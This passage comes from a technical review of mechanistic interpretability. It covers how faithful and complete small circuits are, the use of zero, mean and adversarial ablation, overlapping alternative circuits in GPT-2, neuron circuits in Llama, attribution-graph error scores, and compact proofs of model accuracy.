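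According to Drori, his results show a flaw in the pruning method and are little evidence about whether training sparse models is a good idea. They also don't show that the circuit for quotation marks is wrong. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation and examined that circuit by hand, while Drori mostly used zero ablation. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though a circuit for matching pronouns would then have needed about 100 nodes. He warns more generally against judging circuits only by their size and task loss.

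### Two perfect circuits with 96 edges in common

If a small circuit were the only part of a network capable of a task, repeated searches should keep finding it. Chen and colleagues tried to find alternatives. They learned a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small, with a penalty for size, and then repeated the search with an additional penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. They set all the other edges to zero. (They call the results "sheaves", their term for circuits that work without any signal from the rest of the network.)

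On the indirect object task, both circuits always preferred the right name. The first has 1,158 edges and the second 1,289, but they share only 96, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks or subsets of tasks, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%. The overlap in components is higher, at 64% on the indirect object task, but this is weak evidence that the circuits are similar, because each uses around 70% of all components, and random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

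The two circuits are probably less independent than one would think from the 4.1% figure. Removing the first circuit leaves about 31,300 edges, including 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289. With only these edges, the right name scores higher just 46% of the time, slightly below chance. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to the second circuit, or the other 30,000 edges disrupt it, which would mean that edges outside a working circuit have a large effect.

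The evidence for a shared core is fairly strong. Twenty searches with the overlap penalty produced circuits that all contained the same 11 edges. These 11 edges alone gave more than 90% accuracy, and three of them alone gave 86.7%. Removing those three edges reduced the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the core isn't indispensable. When they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks and banned the three edges, they still found small circuits that worked for each order. They also removed the edges from the intact model:

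| Core edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is necessary, but removing any two of the three makes the model prefer the wrong name. Testing one edge at a time would therefore miss the importance of all three. The result is odd because the edges form a chain, so removing any one should break it. Other routes evidently make up for one missing edge but not for two.

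The chain runs from the input to the first MLP, then to attention head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as one of the "negative" heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. The circuit includes no edge that controls where the head attends, so under zero ablation it attends equally to every token available to it. If it lowers the logit of every name it attends to, it lowers "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once, and "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. If this is the explanation, the three-edge circuit gets the right answers from a head that lowers the logit of the right answer in the intact model.

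### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues explain their findings with the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. It holds that for a given task, a language model contains several circuits that all reproduce the behaviour but have little structure in common. Their mathematical argument for it extends the example of the six connections, and relies on three assumptions:

- **Additivity.** Each edge adds a term to the residual stream, and ablating the edge removes only that term. This version of the model has no layer normalisation.
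- **Local linearity.** Each edge makes a fixed contribution to the logits on a given prompt, and the effects of several edges add up, apart from a small error.
- **A safe margin.** On every prompt, the full model's highest logit leads the next by at least γ, and each circuit's logits stay within γ/2 of the full model's. The circuit then makes the same prediction.

For a finite set of prompts, we can list everything an edge contributes to the relevant logits. If there are 100 prompts and two relevant logits, the list has 200 numbers. The effect of a circuit is the sum of its edges' lists. Finding two circuits with the same effect therefore means finding two subsets with nearly the same sum, and the number of subsets is enormous:

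```
circuits with s edges out of E   =  E! / (s! (E − s)!)
distinguishable effects          ≤  (2sB/δ + 1)^D
```

Here B is the largest contribution of any edge to any logit, δ is the size below which we ignore differences, and D is the length of the lists. If there are more circuits than distinguishable effects, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. If enough circuits have nearly the same effect, at least two of them must have few edges in common.

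With 32,500 edges, there are about 10^1,937 possible circuits of 1,000 edges. Suppose no edge changes a logit by more than 1, and differences below 0.5 don't count. Each logit then has about 4,000 distinguishable values, and a coincidence is certain only if fewer than about 540 logits are compared, such as those for two names on 270 prompts. The proof treats the whole output of each head or MLP as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small only 156 edges, so the same assumptions guarantee a coincidence for at most nine prompts. Coincidences may still be common on larger sets, because each edge probably contributes similar amounts on similar prompts, but the counting argument no longer guarantees them.

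Two of the other assumptions are harder to defend. Chen and colleagues assume that when two circuits agree with each other, they also agree with the full model, but both circuits could give the same wrong answer. They also assume linearity, which is only supposed to hold near the full model, whereas the circuits in their experiments lack more than 95% of its edges. Leaving out normalisation also removes the step that made a large difference in Drori's experiments. The theorem makes it plausible that many circuits can reproduce a behaviour, but it doesn't prove this for GPT-2.

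### Whether zero ablation could produce the result

Setting 96% of the edges to zero puts a network into a state it never reaches on ordinary text, so the circuits might work only in that state. Chen and colleagues also ran searches in which the removed edges carried signals from a different prompt. One of their methods, Edge Pruning, learns a mask much as their own method does. For Edge Pruning, the table gives the lowest overlap between any two circuits it found for the indirect object task:

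| Search | Removed edges carry | Goal | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, with overlap penalty | Zero | The right name | 4.1% |
| Their method, without overlap penalty | Zero | The right name | 18.5% |
| Edge Pruning | Signals from another prompt | The right name | 6.4% |
| Edge Pruning | Signals from another prompt | The full model's output probabilities | 34.0% |

Zero ablation can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap can be as low as 6.4% with neither zero ablation nor a penalty. Circuits had much more in common when the goal of the search also included reproducing the probabilities of all the other tokens. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the stricter goal retains edges unrelated to the task. It also fits the idea that a circuit needs only part of the model's signal to get the name right, and that many different parts would each be enough.

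But zero ablation does seem to increase the variety of circuits. The researchers ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it tested heads within a layer. When removed edges carried signals from another prompt, the circuits all shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them (29%). With zero ablation, they all shared only 302 of 6,951 (4%). The zero-ablation circuits were also about six times larger on average and slightly less accurate.

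Chen and colleagues go further and say that the alternative circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally. Their ablation experiments don't establish that. The circuits' edges all exist in the model, but an edge may carry a different signal once most of the others are removed. Testing the claim would require comparing the circuits' activations before and after ablation, as Drori did for his own circuits.

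### Two hundred neurons for subject and verb

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives the best recent evidence that a small part of a large model can produce most of a behaviour. It studies how Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on the logit gap between the two verb forms, kept the highest-ranked ones and mean-ablated the others.

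They scored each circuit in two ways:

```
                  gap with only the circuit  −  gap with all neurons ablated
faithfulness  =  ------------------------------------------------------------
                  gap in the intact model    −  gap with all neurons ablated

completeness  =  the same, with only the circuit's complement in place of the circuit
```

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, came close to both. Earlier work found neurons to be a poor basis for small circuits, but it measured the MLP's output after the final matrix had mixed the neurons. Measuring the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating influence then made them as small as circuits of learned features.

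If the neurons' contributions add up, completeness is always 1 minus faithfulness, so it adds no information beyond faithfulness. Both scores could then be perfect even though two groups of neurons outside the circuit contribute 3 and −3. Completeness helps when contributions don't add up, for instance if the complement contains a backup that can do the task alone. In the six-connection model, it would correctly show that neither half is complete.

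Bushnaq suspected that cancelling ablations might also affect recent work on neurons, but he hadn't checked. Ablations have less opportunity to cancel when researchers rank neurons than when an algorithm tries many combinations and keeps whichever works best. Drori similarly expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his own circuits, because the graphs' pruning doesn't directly optimise the final loss.

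The result applies to neurons, and the connections between them look much less sparse. When the researchers ranked edges among the 1,000 most influential neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get a faithfulness above 80%, or about 100 incoming connections per neuron if the circuit used all 1,000. The ablations also left the attention heads running, and the averages kept everything that doesn't vary between sentences. So the experiment shows that a few hundred neurons carry most of the information that MLPs contribute to choosing the verb form, but not that these neurons could produce the verb without the rest of the model.

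The researchers also intervened on neurons without ablating everything else. On the prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they selected 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total logit they were tracing. They sorted 23 of these with clear descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. In a set of 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

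These interventions show that the chosen neurons influence the answer in a nearly intact model, which accuracy in isolation can't show. They don't measure how much the remaining neurons contribute together. The experiments by Chen and colleagues show that many circuits are sufficient, but not which of them the intact model uses. The findings are compatible, because a model could rely on a few hundred neurons for verb agreement and still connect them through far more edges than any one circuit needs to produce the right answer.

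## Measuring the total effect of what a circuit leaves out

Running a circuit in isolation shows whether it can do the task. Finding out how much the rest of the network contributes requires measuring the omitted connections as a group. The measures that take the least compute use only the weights, while the most demanding require running the network many times to search for the combination of ablations that does the most damage.

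### Comparing weights inside a module and across its boundary

The normalised cut is the share of a module's connection weight that crosses its boundary:

```
normalised cut  =  boundary weight / (2 · internal weight + boundary weight)
```

The denominator is the total weight attached to the module's units. Internal connections count twice because both of their ends are in the module. An isolated module has a cut of 0, and a module with no internal connections has a cut of 1.

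Suppose a module has 50 internal connections of weight 1 and 5,000 boundary connections of weight 0.01. The weights in each set add up to 50, so the cut is 50/150, or 0.33. If we add up squared weights instead, the internal total is still 50 but the boundary total is only 0.5. The cut falls to 0.005, which makes the module look almost isolated.

Squared weights suit independent signals, while magnitudes suit signals that all push the same way at once. If all 5,000 boundary connections fed one unit and their signals had a variance of 1, the standard deviation of their sum would be 0.7 if the signals were independent and 50 if they all pushed the same way. A correlation of 0.02 between each pair of signals would raise it from 0.7 to 7.1, as much as 50 independent internal connections would contribute to that unit. The weights alone don't show how correlated the signals are or how much the output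 depends on the unit.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether more modular weights go with simpler computation, mainly in the image classifier DeiT-III. Zhang used an algorithm to divide each MLP's units into groups with few connections between them, then added up the groups' normalised cuts. Because sparse networks are easier to divide, Zhang compared this total with the average for copies whose weights had been shuffled. The original network's total was 0.27 lower than that average. Pruning widened the gap to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed, so it made the weights much more modular.

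Pruning did not reduce the share of nodes that a circuit needed. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decision about whether an image belonged to the class, with all other nodes held at their average activations. Zhang compared circuits that matched their networks equally well, and limited the amplification by layer normalisation that had made Drori's circuits look too small. On average, a circuit needed 15.0% of the nodes in the original network and 15.6–15.9% in the pruned ones. Circuits in the pruned networks contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout those networks.

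### Ablating the weak connections together

A more direct test is to ablate all the weak boundary connections at once. The experimenter chooses a cut-off for "weak", replaces the signals of every boundary connection below it with signals from another prompt, and leaves everything else running. Comparing the result with single ablations shows whether the connections interact:

```
interaction  =  effect of ablating the whole group
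                −  sum of the effects of ablating each member alone
```

A positive interaction can mean that the connections back each other up, so the damage appears only when several are missing. A negative interaction can mean that they form a chain, in which breaking any one link does all the damage. Adding up the single effects then counts the same damage several times.

The measured interaction also depends on the scale. In the earlier example of a model with a logit gap of 5, 1,000 weak edges contributed 0.003 each. Ablating them all reduces the gap by 3, which is the sum of the single effects. In KL divergence, the single effects add up to only 0.00003 nats, but the joint effect is 0.10 nats, more than 3,000 times as much. This happens even though the edges don't interact, because the divergence grows faster than the change in the logits. The logits are therefore the better scale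 for detecting interactions, while the divergence is better for judging how much the whole group matters.

Real groups can behave either way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined four attention edges that carried about two-thirds of the effect of an intervention on a language model. Ablating the edges separately removed a total of 0.472 on the study's scale, and ablating them together removed 0.532, or 13% more. The interaction was larger in small models that *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) trained to sort. Ablating certain components lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points each when done separately, but by an average of 25 points when done together. The combined drop varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

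An experimenter can also run the test in reverse, by putting weights back. Zhang removed 70% of DeiT-III's weights without retraining, choosing those with the smallest product of weight and input. This lowered the network's accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Zhang then restored only the removed weights that connected two nodes of the original alligator circuit, and accuracy returned to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the removed weights within each class's circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the correct class's log-probability. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between randomly chosen nodes, reversed at most 42%.

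These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. The removed weights were individually among the least important by a standard score, yet together they made the difference between recognising most alligators and missing half of them. But most of that effect came from weak connections inside the circuit rather than from those around it. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because different sets of weights can repair the same damage.)

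### Groups of growing size

A single group ablation doesn't show whether the damage comes from a few members or from all of them. To find out, an experimenter can ablate random groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 weak connections and see how the damage grows. If the weak inputs all have a weight of 0.01 and a variance of 1, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation of what each group contributes is:

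| Connections in the group | Independent inputs | Correlation of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The two cases look the same at 100 connections but differ by a factor of more than three at 10,000, so extrapolating from small groups would miss a contribution spread across many connections. For small changes, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change in the logits. The divergence per connection therefore stays constant if the inputs are independent and rises with group size if they share a signal.

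Replacing random groups of components also tests how much damage a network can tolerate. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of all nodes with their averages, the original DeiT-III kept 76% of its accuracy. The networks with 70% of their weights removed kept 50–55%, and those with 90% removed kept 1–2%. The pruned networks had more modular weights, but they depended more on having nearly all of their nodes.

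Random groups of edges are also a useful control for a chosen circuit. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained models to concentrate a task in fewer edges, then extracted small circuits from them. Removing the circuit for indirect object identification lowered accuracy to 52%, whereas removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. But there were few random edges, so this result is weak evidence of what thousands of them would do together. Accuracy is also a poor measure because it can stay flat while the margin shrinks. Senthil Kumar found that performance often remained stable through many rounds of cuts and then collapsed after a single one.

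### Testing the circuit and its complement

So far the experimenter has started with a working model and damaged part of it. The alternative is to start with a model running on a corrupted prompt and restore part of the clean signal. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues for using both, because inputs can combine in different ways. Suppose a unit has inputs A and B, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

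| The unit's output is | Both clean | Only A corrupted | Both corrupted | Only A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both inputs are 1 (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if either input is 1 (OR) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the sum of the inputs (ADDER) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting A makes it look irrelevant in the OR case, and restoring A makes it look irrelevant in the AND case.

The same logic applies if A is a whole circuit and B is its complement. The study of verb agreement in Llama also tested the complement separately. If we express each part's performance as a share of the intact model's, the two shares sum to 1 when the parts' contributions are additive, to 2 when either part can do the task alone, and to about 0 when the task needs both.

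Wang and colleagues had used a stricter test on their indirect object circuit. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes its formula, in which F is performance, C is the circuit, M is the whole model and K is any part of the circuit:

```
incompleteness for K  =  | F(C without K)  −  F(M without K) |
```

If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing K should damage the circuit and the model equally. In the OR case, suppose the circuit contains A but not B. It works perfectly by itself, but when A is removed from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the full model still outputs 1. The incompleteness is therefore 1, which reveals that the circuit omits the backup, B.

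A full test would have to try every possible K, and a circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested samples. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in 19 circuits that were small enough, but the aim was to see whether a smaller circuit would also work. Eleven of the 19 contained no unnecessary edges. Ablating edges in pairs also revealed dependencies that single ablations had missed. However, these tests cover only the edges that a circuit keeps, and there are far more combinations outside it.

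### How far small circuits fall short

Adding connections to a circuit one group at a time shows how much each group contributes to the model's output. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) does this for ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It treats each message that an attention head carries from one token position to another as a separate connection, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million connections on a 100-token prompt.

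For each of several thousand short passages from Wikipedia, they built subgraphs of 26 sizes, always adding the available edge that contributed most to the vector it fed into. They removed all other edges and compared the output with the full model's:

```
total variation  =  ½ · sum over tokens of |full model's probability − subgraph's probability|
```

If the full model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the subgraph gives them 60% and 40%, the total variation is 0.3.

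About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. With 1% of the edges, the subgraphs recovered the tokens that make up the top 40–60% of the full model's probability. Recovering more than that took about ten times as many edges, each with little effect. Kervadec and colleagues think the rest of the output comes from many relatively independent paths whose effects add up. On this account, the weak contributions refine the model's probabilities but don't determine its top answer.

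The method probably overstates how many edges a model needs. It ranks edges by the size of the vectors they carry, so it can miss a small vector that has a large effect. It also sets removed edges to zero, so some of the later edges may only restore constants that the model relies on. A better search might find a smaller subgraph with the same error.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, show how much the search can matter. They looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to one question at a time, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model with 386,713 edges between its heads and MLPs. Many of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. They scored each circuit by how far it departed from the full model:

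```
                  | L(model) − L(circuit) |
deviation  =  ---------------------------------------
              | L(model) − L(model, corrupted question) |

score      =  1 − deviation,  or 0 if the deviation is above 1
```

L is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The corrupted question lacks the key clue. A perfect circuit scores 1, and a circuit scores 0 if its L differs from the full model's by at least as much as removing the clue would change the model's L.

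Circuits of 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, scored about 0.6 on average. This doesn't show that the other 98.7% of the edges contribute 40% of the behaviour, because the score falls equally whether a circuit favours the right answer too strongly or too weakly. Some of the deviation may therefore come from removing edges that oppose the right answer. The score also divides the deviation by the change in L from removing the clue, which can be tiny. On one marketing question, L was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the corrupted question and 0.10 for the circuit. The circuit's L was only 0.14 away from the model's, but the circuit scored 0 because removing the clue changed L by only 0.12.

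The shortfall also depends on the method used to find the circuit. With plain EAP-IG, Wu and Barez needed about 200,000 of the network's edges (51.7%) to reach a score of 0.6. They reached the same score with 5,000 edges when, for each question, they ranked the edges separately on the original wording and on nine paraphrases, built a circuit from each ranking, and kept the best of the ten. So up to half the network's edges can look necessary simply because single-edge scores are too noisy to select the right combination.

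Keeping the best of ten also inflates the score, because Wu and Barez selected and evaluated the circuits with the same measure on the same question. If the scores of ten circuits were spread evenly between 0 and 0.66, a typical circuit would score 0.33 but the best would average 0.6. Still, two results suggest that the selected circuits didn't score well by luck alone. For one indirect object sentence, the ten circuits and a circuit for the general task all had 66 of their 500 edges in common. Wu and Barez also reduced GPT-2's gender bias by suppressing gender-related features that they had found through the circuits. The bias fell by 0.81 logits when they used the highest-scoring circuits and by 0.23 when they used the lowest-scoring ones.

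### How attribution graphs account for omissions

Attribution graphs explicitly record what they leave unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, the top prediction stayed the same on only half of a set of test prompts.

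Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes to the graph. Each error node supplies the part of an MLP's output that the features miss, as a fixed vector for the given prompt. It has edges to later features but no incoming edges. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Whatever the features miss appears as an edge from an error node, including the sum of any number of contributions too small to notice separately.

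To find out how much the errors matter, they replace each edge with its absolute value and divide by the total for the receiving node, so that every node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With the shares in a matrix A, the influence matrix is:

```
B  =  A + A² + A³ + …  =  (I − A)⁻¹ − I
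```

Two scores summarise the result. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a 2026 paper that applies them to conversations, gives plain definitions. That paper defines the replacement score as the fraction of end-to-end paths, from the prompt's tokens to the output, that run entirely through features. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence. (This has nothing to do with the completeness score for ablated neurons in the Llama study.)

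Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% from a token and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score is the average share of input that doesn't come from error nodes, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.8 = 0.76. Completeness is higher because it counts all of the feature's input to the output as explained, even though part of the feature's own input comes from an error node, whereas the replacement score falls with every step at which an error enters.

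On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. A likely reason is that their longer paths give errors more chances to enter. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

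Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence, keep the top ones until they hold a set share of the total, and then prune the edges in a similar way. By default, they keep about 80% of the influence of the nodes and 98% of what then remains for the edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The pruned nodes count as errors in the scores, so the cost of pruning is visible. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, it was:

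| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17, an average of less than 0.001 per node removed. The smaller graph omits a substantial diffuse contribution, but the completeness score measures its size. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a threshold of 95% and typically keeps 200–700 of 600–5,000 features. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds similar graphs for diffusion models, collects the features it doesn't trace further into "truncation-error" nodes so that the totals still add up.

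These scores can be too pessimistic because they ignore signs. Two errors of 3 and −3 into the same feature cancel, but they count as 6 units of error. The scores can also be too optimistic because they treat the frozen parts of the model as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced "B" to a feature that marks the correct answer, but it didn't show how the model had chosen 1945, because that happened in the attention patterns. For a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

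A high score doesn't establish that the features work as the model does, either. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which is good, but many edges could still be wrong. They also perturbed the original model and its feature-based replacement in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

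### Random and adversarial ablation

Ablating the whole complement at once is only one of many ways to disturb it. In the earlier example of cancellation, a circuit contributed 3 to a logit gap and two nodes outside it contributed 5 and −5, so ablating both nodes did not change the gap.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a much stricter standard for the components into which they split a model's weights. Any set of components that includes the important ones should give the original output, whichever of the others it also includes. They assign each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input and multiply the component by a number m, called a mask:

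```
g ≤ m ≤ 1

g = 1:  the component always stays at full strength
g = 0:  the component can have any strength from 0 to 1
```

To apply this to a circuit, we would set g to 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. The KL divergence from the original output should then stay small for every permitted combination of masks. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Braun and colleagues sample some at random and use gradient ascent to search for the worst ones, adjusting the masks step by step to increase the divergence.

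With masks a and b on the two cancelling nodes, the logit gap is 3 + 5a − 5b. Ablating both nodes tests only the case a = b = 0. If a and b are random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap typically changes by about 2, and it turns negative in 8% of trials. An adversary would choose a = 0 and b = 1, which lowers the gap to −2 and flips the answer. Under the stricter standard, the circuit would have to include both nodes.

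An adversary's advantage over random masks grows when the cancelling contributions are small and numerous. Suppose 500 outside connections each add 0.1 to the gap and another 500 each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically change the gap by 0.9, because most of the changes they make cancel out. An adversary can lower the gap by 50 by removing all the positive connections and keeping the negative ones.

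Random ablation can also miss redundancy outside the circuit. Suppose a task needs a signal that any of ten outside nodes can supply. If each node has a 50% chance of being removed, all ten are missing in only about one trial in 1,000, so the circuit would nearly always appear to work. Ablating the entire complement would reveal the problem, but gradient ascent might miss it, because weakening any one of the ten nodes makes no difference while the others are still there. The strict test therefore supplements ablating the complement but doesn't replace it.

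An adversary with too much freedom can also make a good circuit look bad. Suppose the 1,000 outside connections are noise, each adding or subtracting 0.1 at random on every prompt. They cancel almost completely, and none of them helps on average. But an adversary that chooses new masks for each prompt can remove the connections that are positive on that prompt, and again lower the gap by about 50. It would find the same drop whether the connections carried a computation or only noise.

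Researchers who use adversarial ablation therefore make the adversary choose one set of masks for a whole batch of prompts. With 256 prompts, each noisy connection's average contribution shrinks to about 0.006, and the adversary can lower the average gap by only about 2.5. On new prompts, the same masks would have no effect on average. But removing the 500 connections that always add 0.1 still lowers the gap by 50 on every prompt. Testing the chosen masks on new prompts would therefore separate a consistent contribution from noise, at least for the kinds of prompt in the test. Even then, the search may have missed a worse combination, and only a mathematical bound could rule that out.

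## Proving a limit on the effect of weak connections

The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is would be to run it on every possible input, but there are usually far too many. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a network to shorten such proofs.

A compact proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program calculates a number from the network's weights, and the theorem states that this number is never higher than the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program needs. A program that always returns 0% satisfies the theorem, but its bound is uninformative, or "vacuous". A program that tries every input returns the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A better explanation should allow a higher bound with the same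 number of operations, or the same bound with fewer.

The theorem has to hold even if the explanation is wrong. The program must therefore compute the accuracy bound as if whatever the explanation leaves out took the values that lower accuracy most. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that always inserts the worst possible values. Weak connections lower the bound unless the program can prove that their total effect is small.

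### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are only 64⁴ (16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

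| What the program checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough because attention takes a weighted average. For example, the network must get the input 60, 5, 7, 20 right if it is right on every input that ends in 20, contains 60 and includes only one other number, either 5 or 7.

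Checking only pairs takes less computation, but the program then calculates the worst case for different parts of the network separately, even when they depend on the same number. Suppose the last number affects a wrong answer's logit through two paths, each of which can contribute anything from −5 to 5, and the two contributions always cancel. The total is always zero, but the separate worst cases add up to 10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy was 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

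A weak contribution can badly damage a proof if it is bounded loosely. The direct path's virtual weights are only about 2.5 in size, while the head's copying path favours the right number by about 22 on average. But when the program bounded most of the direct path using only singular values, a standard measure of a matrix's size, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. A better way of bounding the same weights guaranteed 63% accuracy.

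### Why small remainders compound

Suppose a network multiplies two matrices, and an explanation approximates them as A and B, leaving the remainders E and F:

```
(A + E)(B + F)  =  AB + AF + EB + EF
```

Let all the matrices be 100 × 100. Every entry of A and B is 1, and every entry of E and F is either 0.1 or −0.1. Each entry of a product is then a sum of 100 terms:

| Product | Size of each term | Sum if all signs agree | Typical sum if signs are random |
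|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| AF | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| EB | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| EF | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |

If we know only the sizes of the entries, we have to allow for a total error of 21, although the typical error is about 1.4. We can get a tighter limit by calculating AF and EB exactly, which takes little work because the rows of A are all the same, and so are the columns of B. EF has no shortcut like this, so we either multiply it out in full or assume that it could be as large as 1.

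Each additional matrix widens the gap between the worst case and the typical case. In a product of four such remainders, a typical entry is still about 0.1, but the worst case is 100.

In Gross and colleagues' networks, the product of four matrices is a 64 × 64 table of attention scores, one for each combination of the last number and the number it attends to. If the explanation were exactly right, every row would contain the same steadily rising scores. The table is very close to this. Its largest singular value is about 7,800, and the next is about 13.

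To avoid multiplying out the whole table, Gross and colleagues split each of the four matrices into one or two simple parts and a remainder. This produces 36 products. The program can calculate 35 of them cheaply and exactly, but the last is the product of the four remainders. This product could mislead the head if its entries varied too much within a row. In one network, the largest difference within a row was just under 1.85, whereas the explained part of the table separates neighbouring numbers by about 7. The proofs had to use a bound on this difference instead:

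| Method | Largest difference within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some of them and bound the result row by row | 5.67 |
| Take the largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 |
| Bound each remainder separately, row by row | 97 |
| Multiply the remainders' overall sizes (root of the sum of squares) | 2,732 |

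An error of 97 could make the head confuse numbers 14 apart, and an error of 2,732 could make it confuse 0 with 63. Switching from partial multiplication to separate bounds lowered the accuracy guaranteed for the same network from 64% to 29%.

Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless because they know of no pattern that would explain why the remainders stay small when multiplied together. They suspect that often no short explanation exists, which would make the method hard to extend to networks with many layers.

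### Many small contributions with a known pattern

Many small contributions are easier to handle if an explanation covers them together. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers on a 59-hour clock, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Each of the 512 neurons in its MLP contributes a little to the answer.

Most of these neurons respond to a wave with a particular frequency k and phase φ. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron's effect on the logits is also a wave, with almost exactly twice the phase. They treated each neuron's contribution as a thin rectangle under a curve. The sum over neurons then approximates an integral with a known value:

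```
∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ  =  ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))
```

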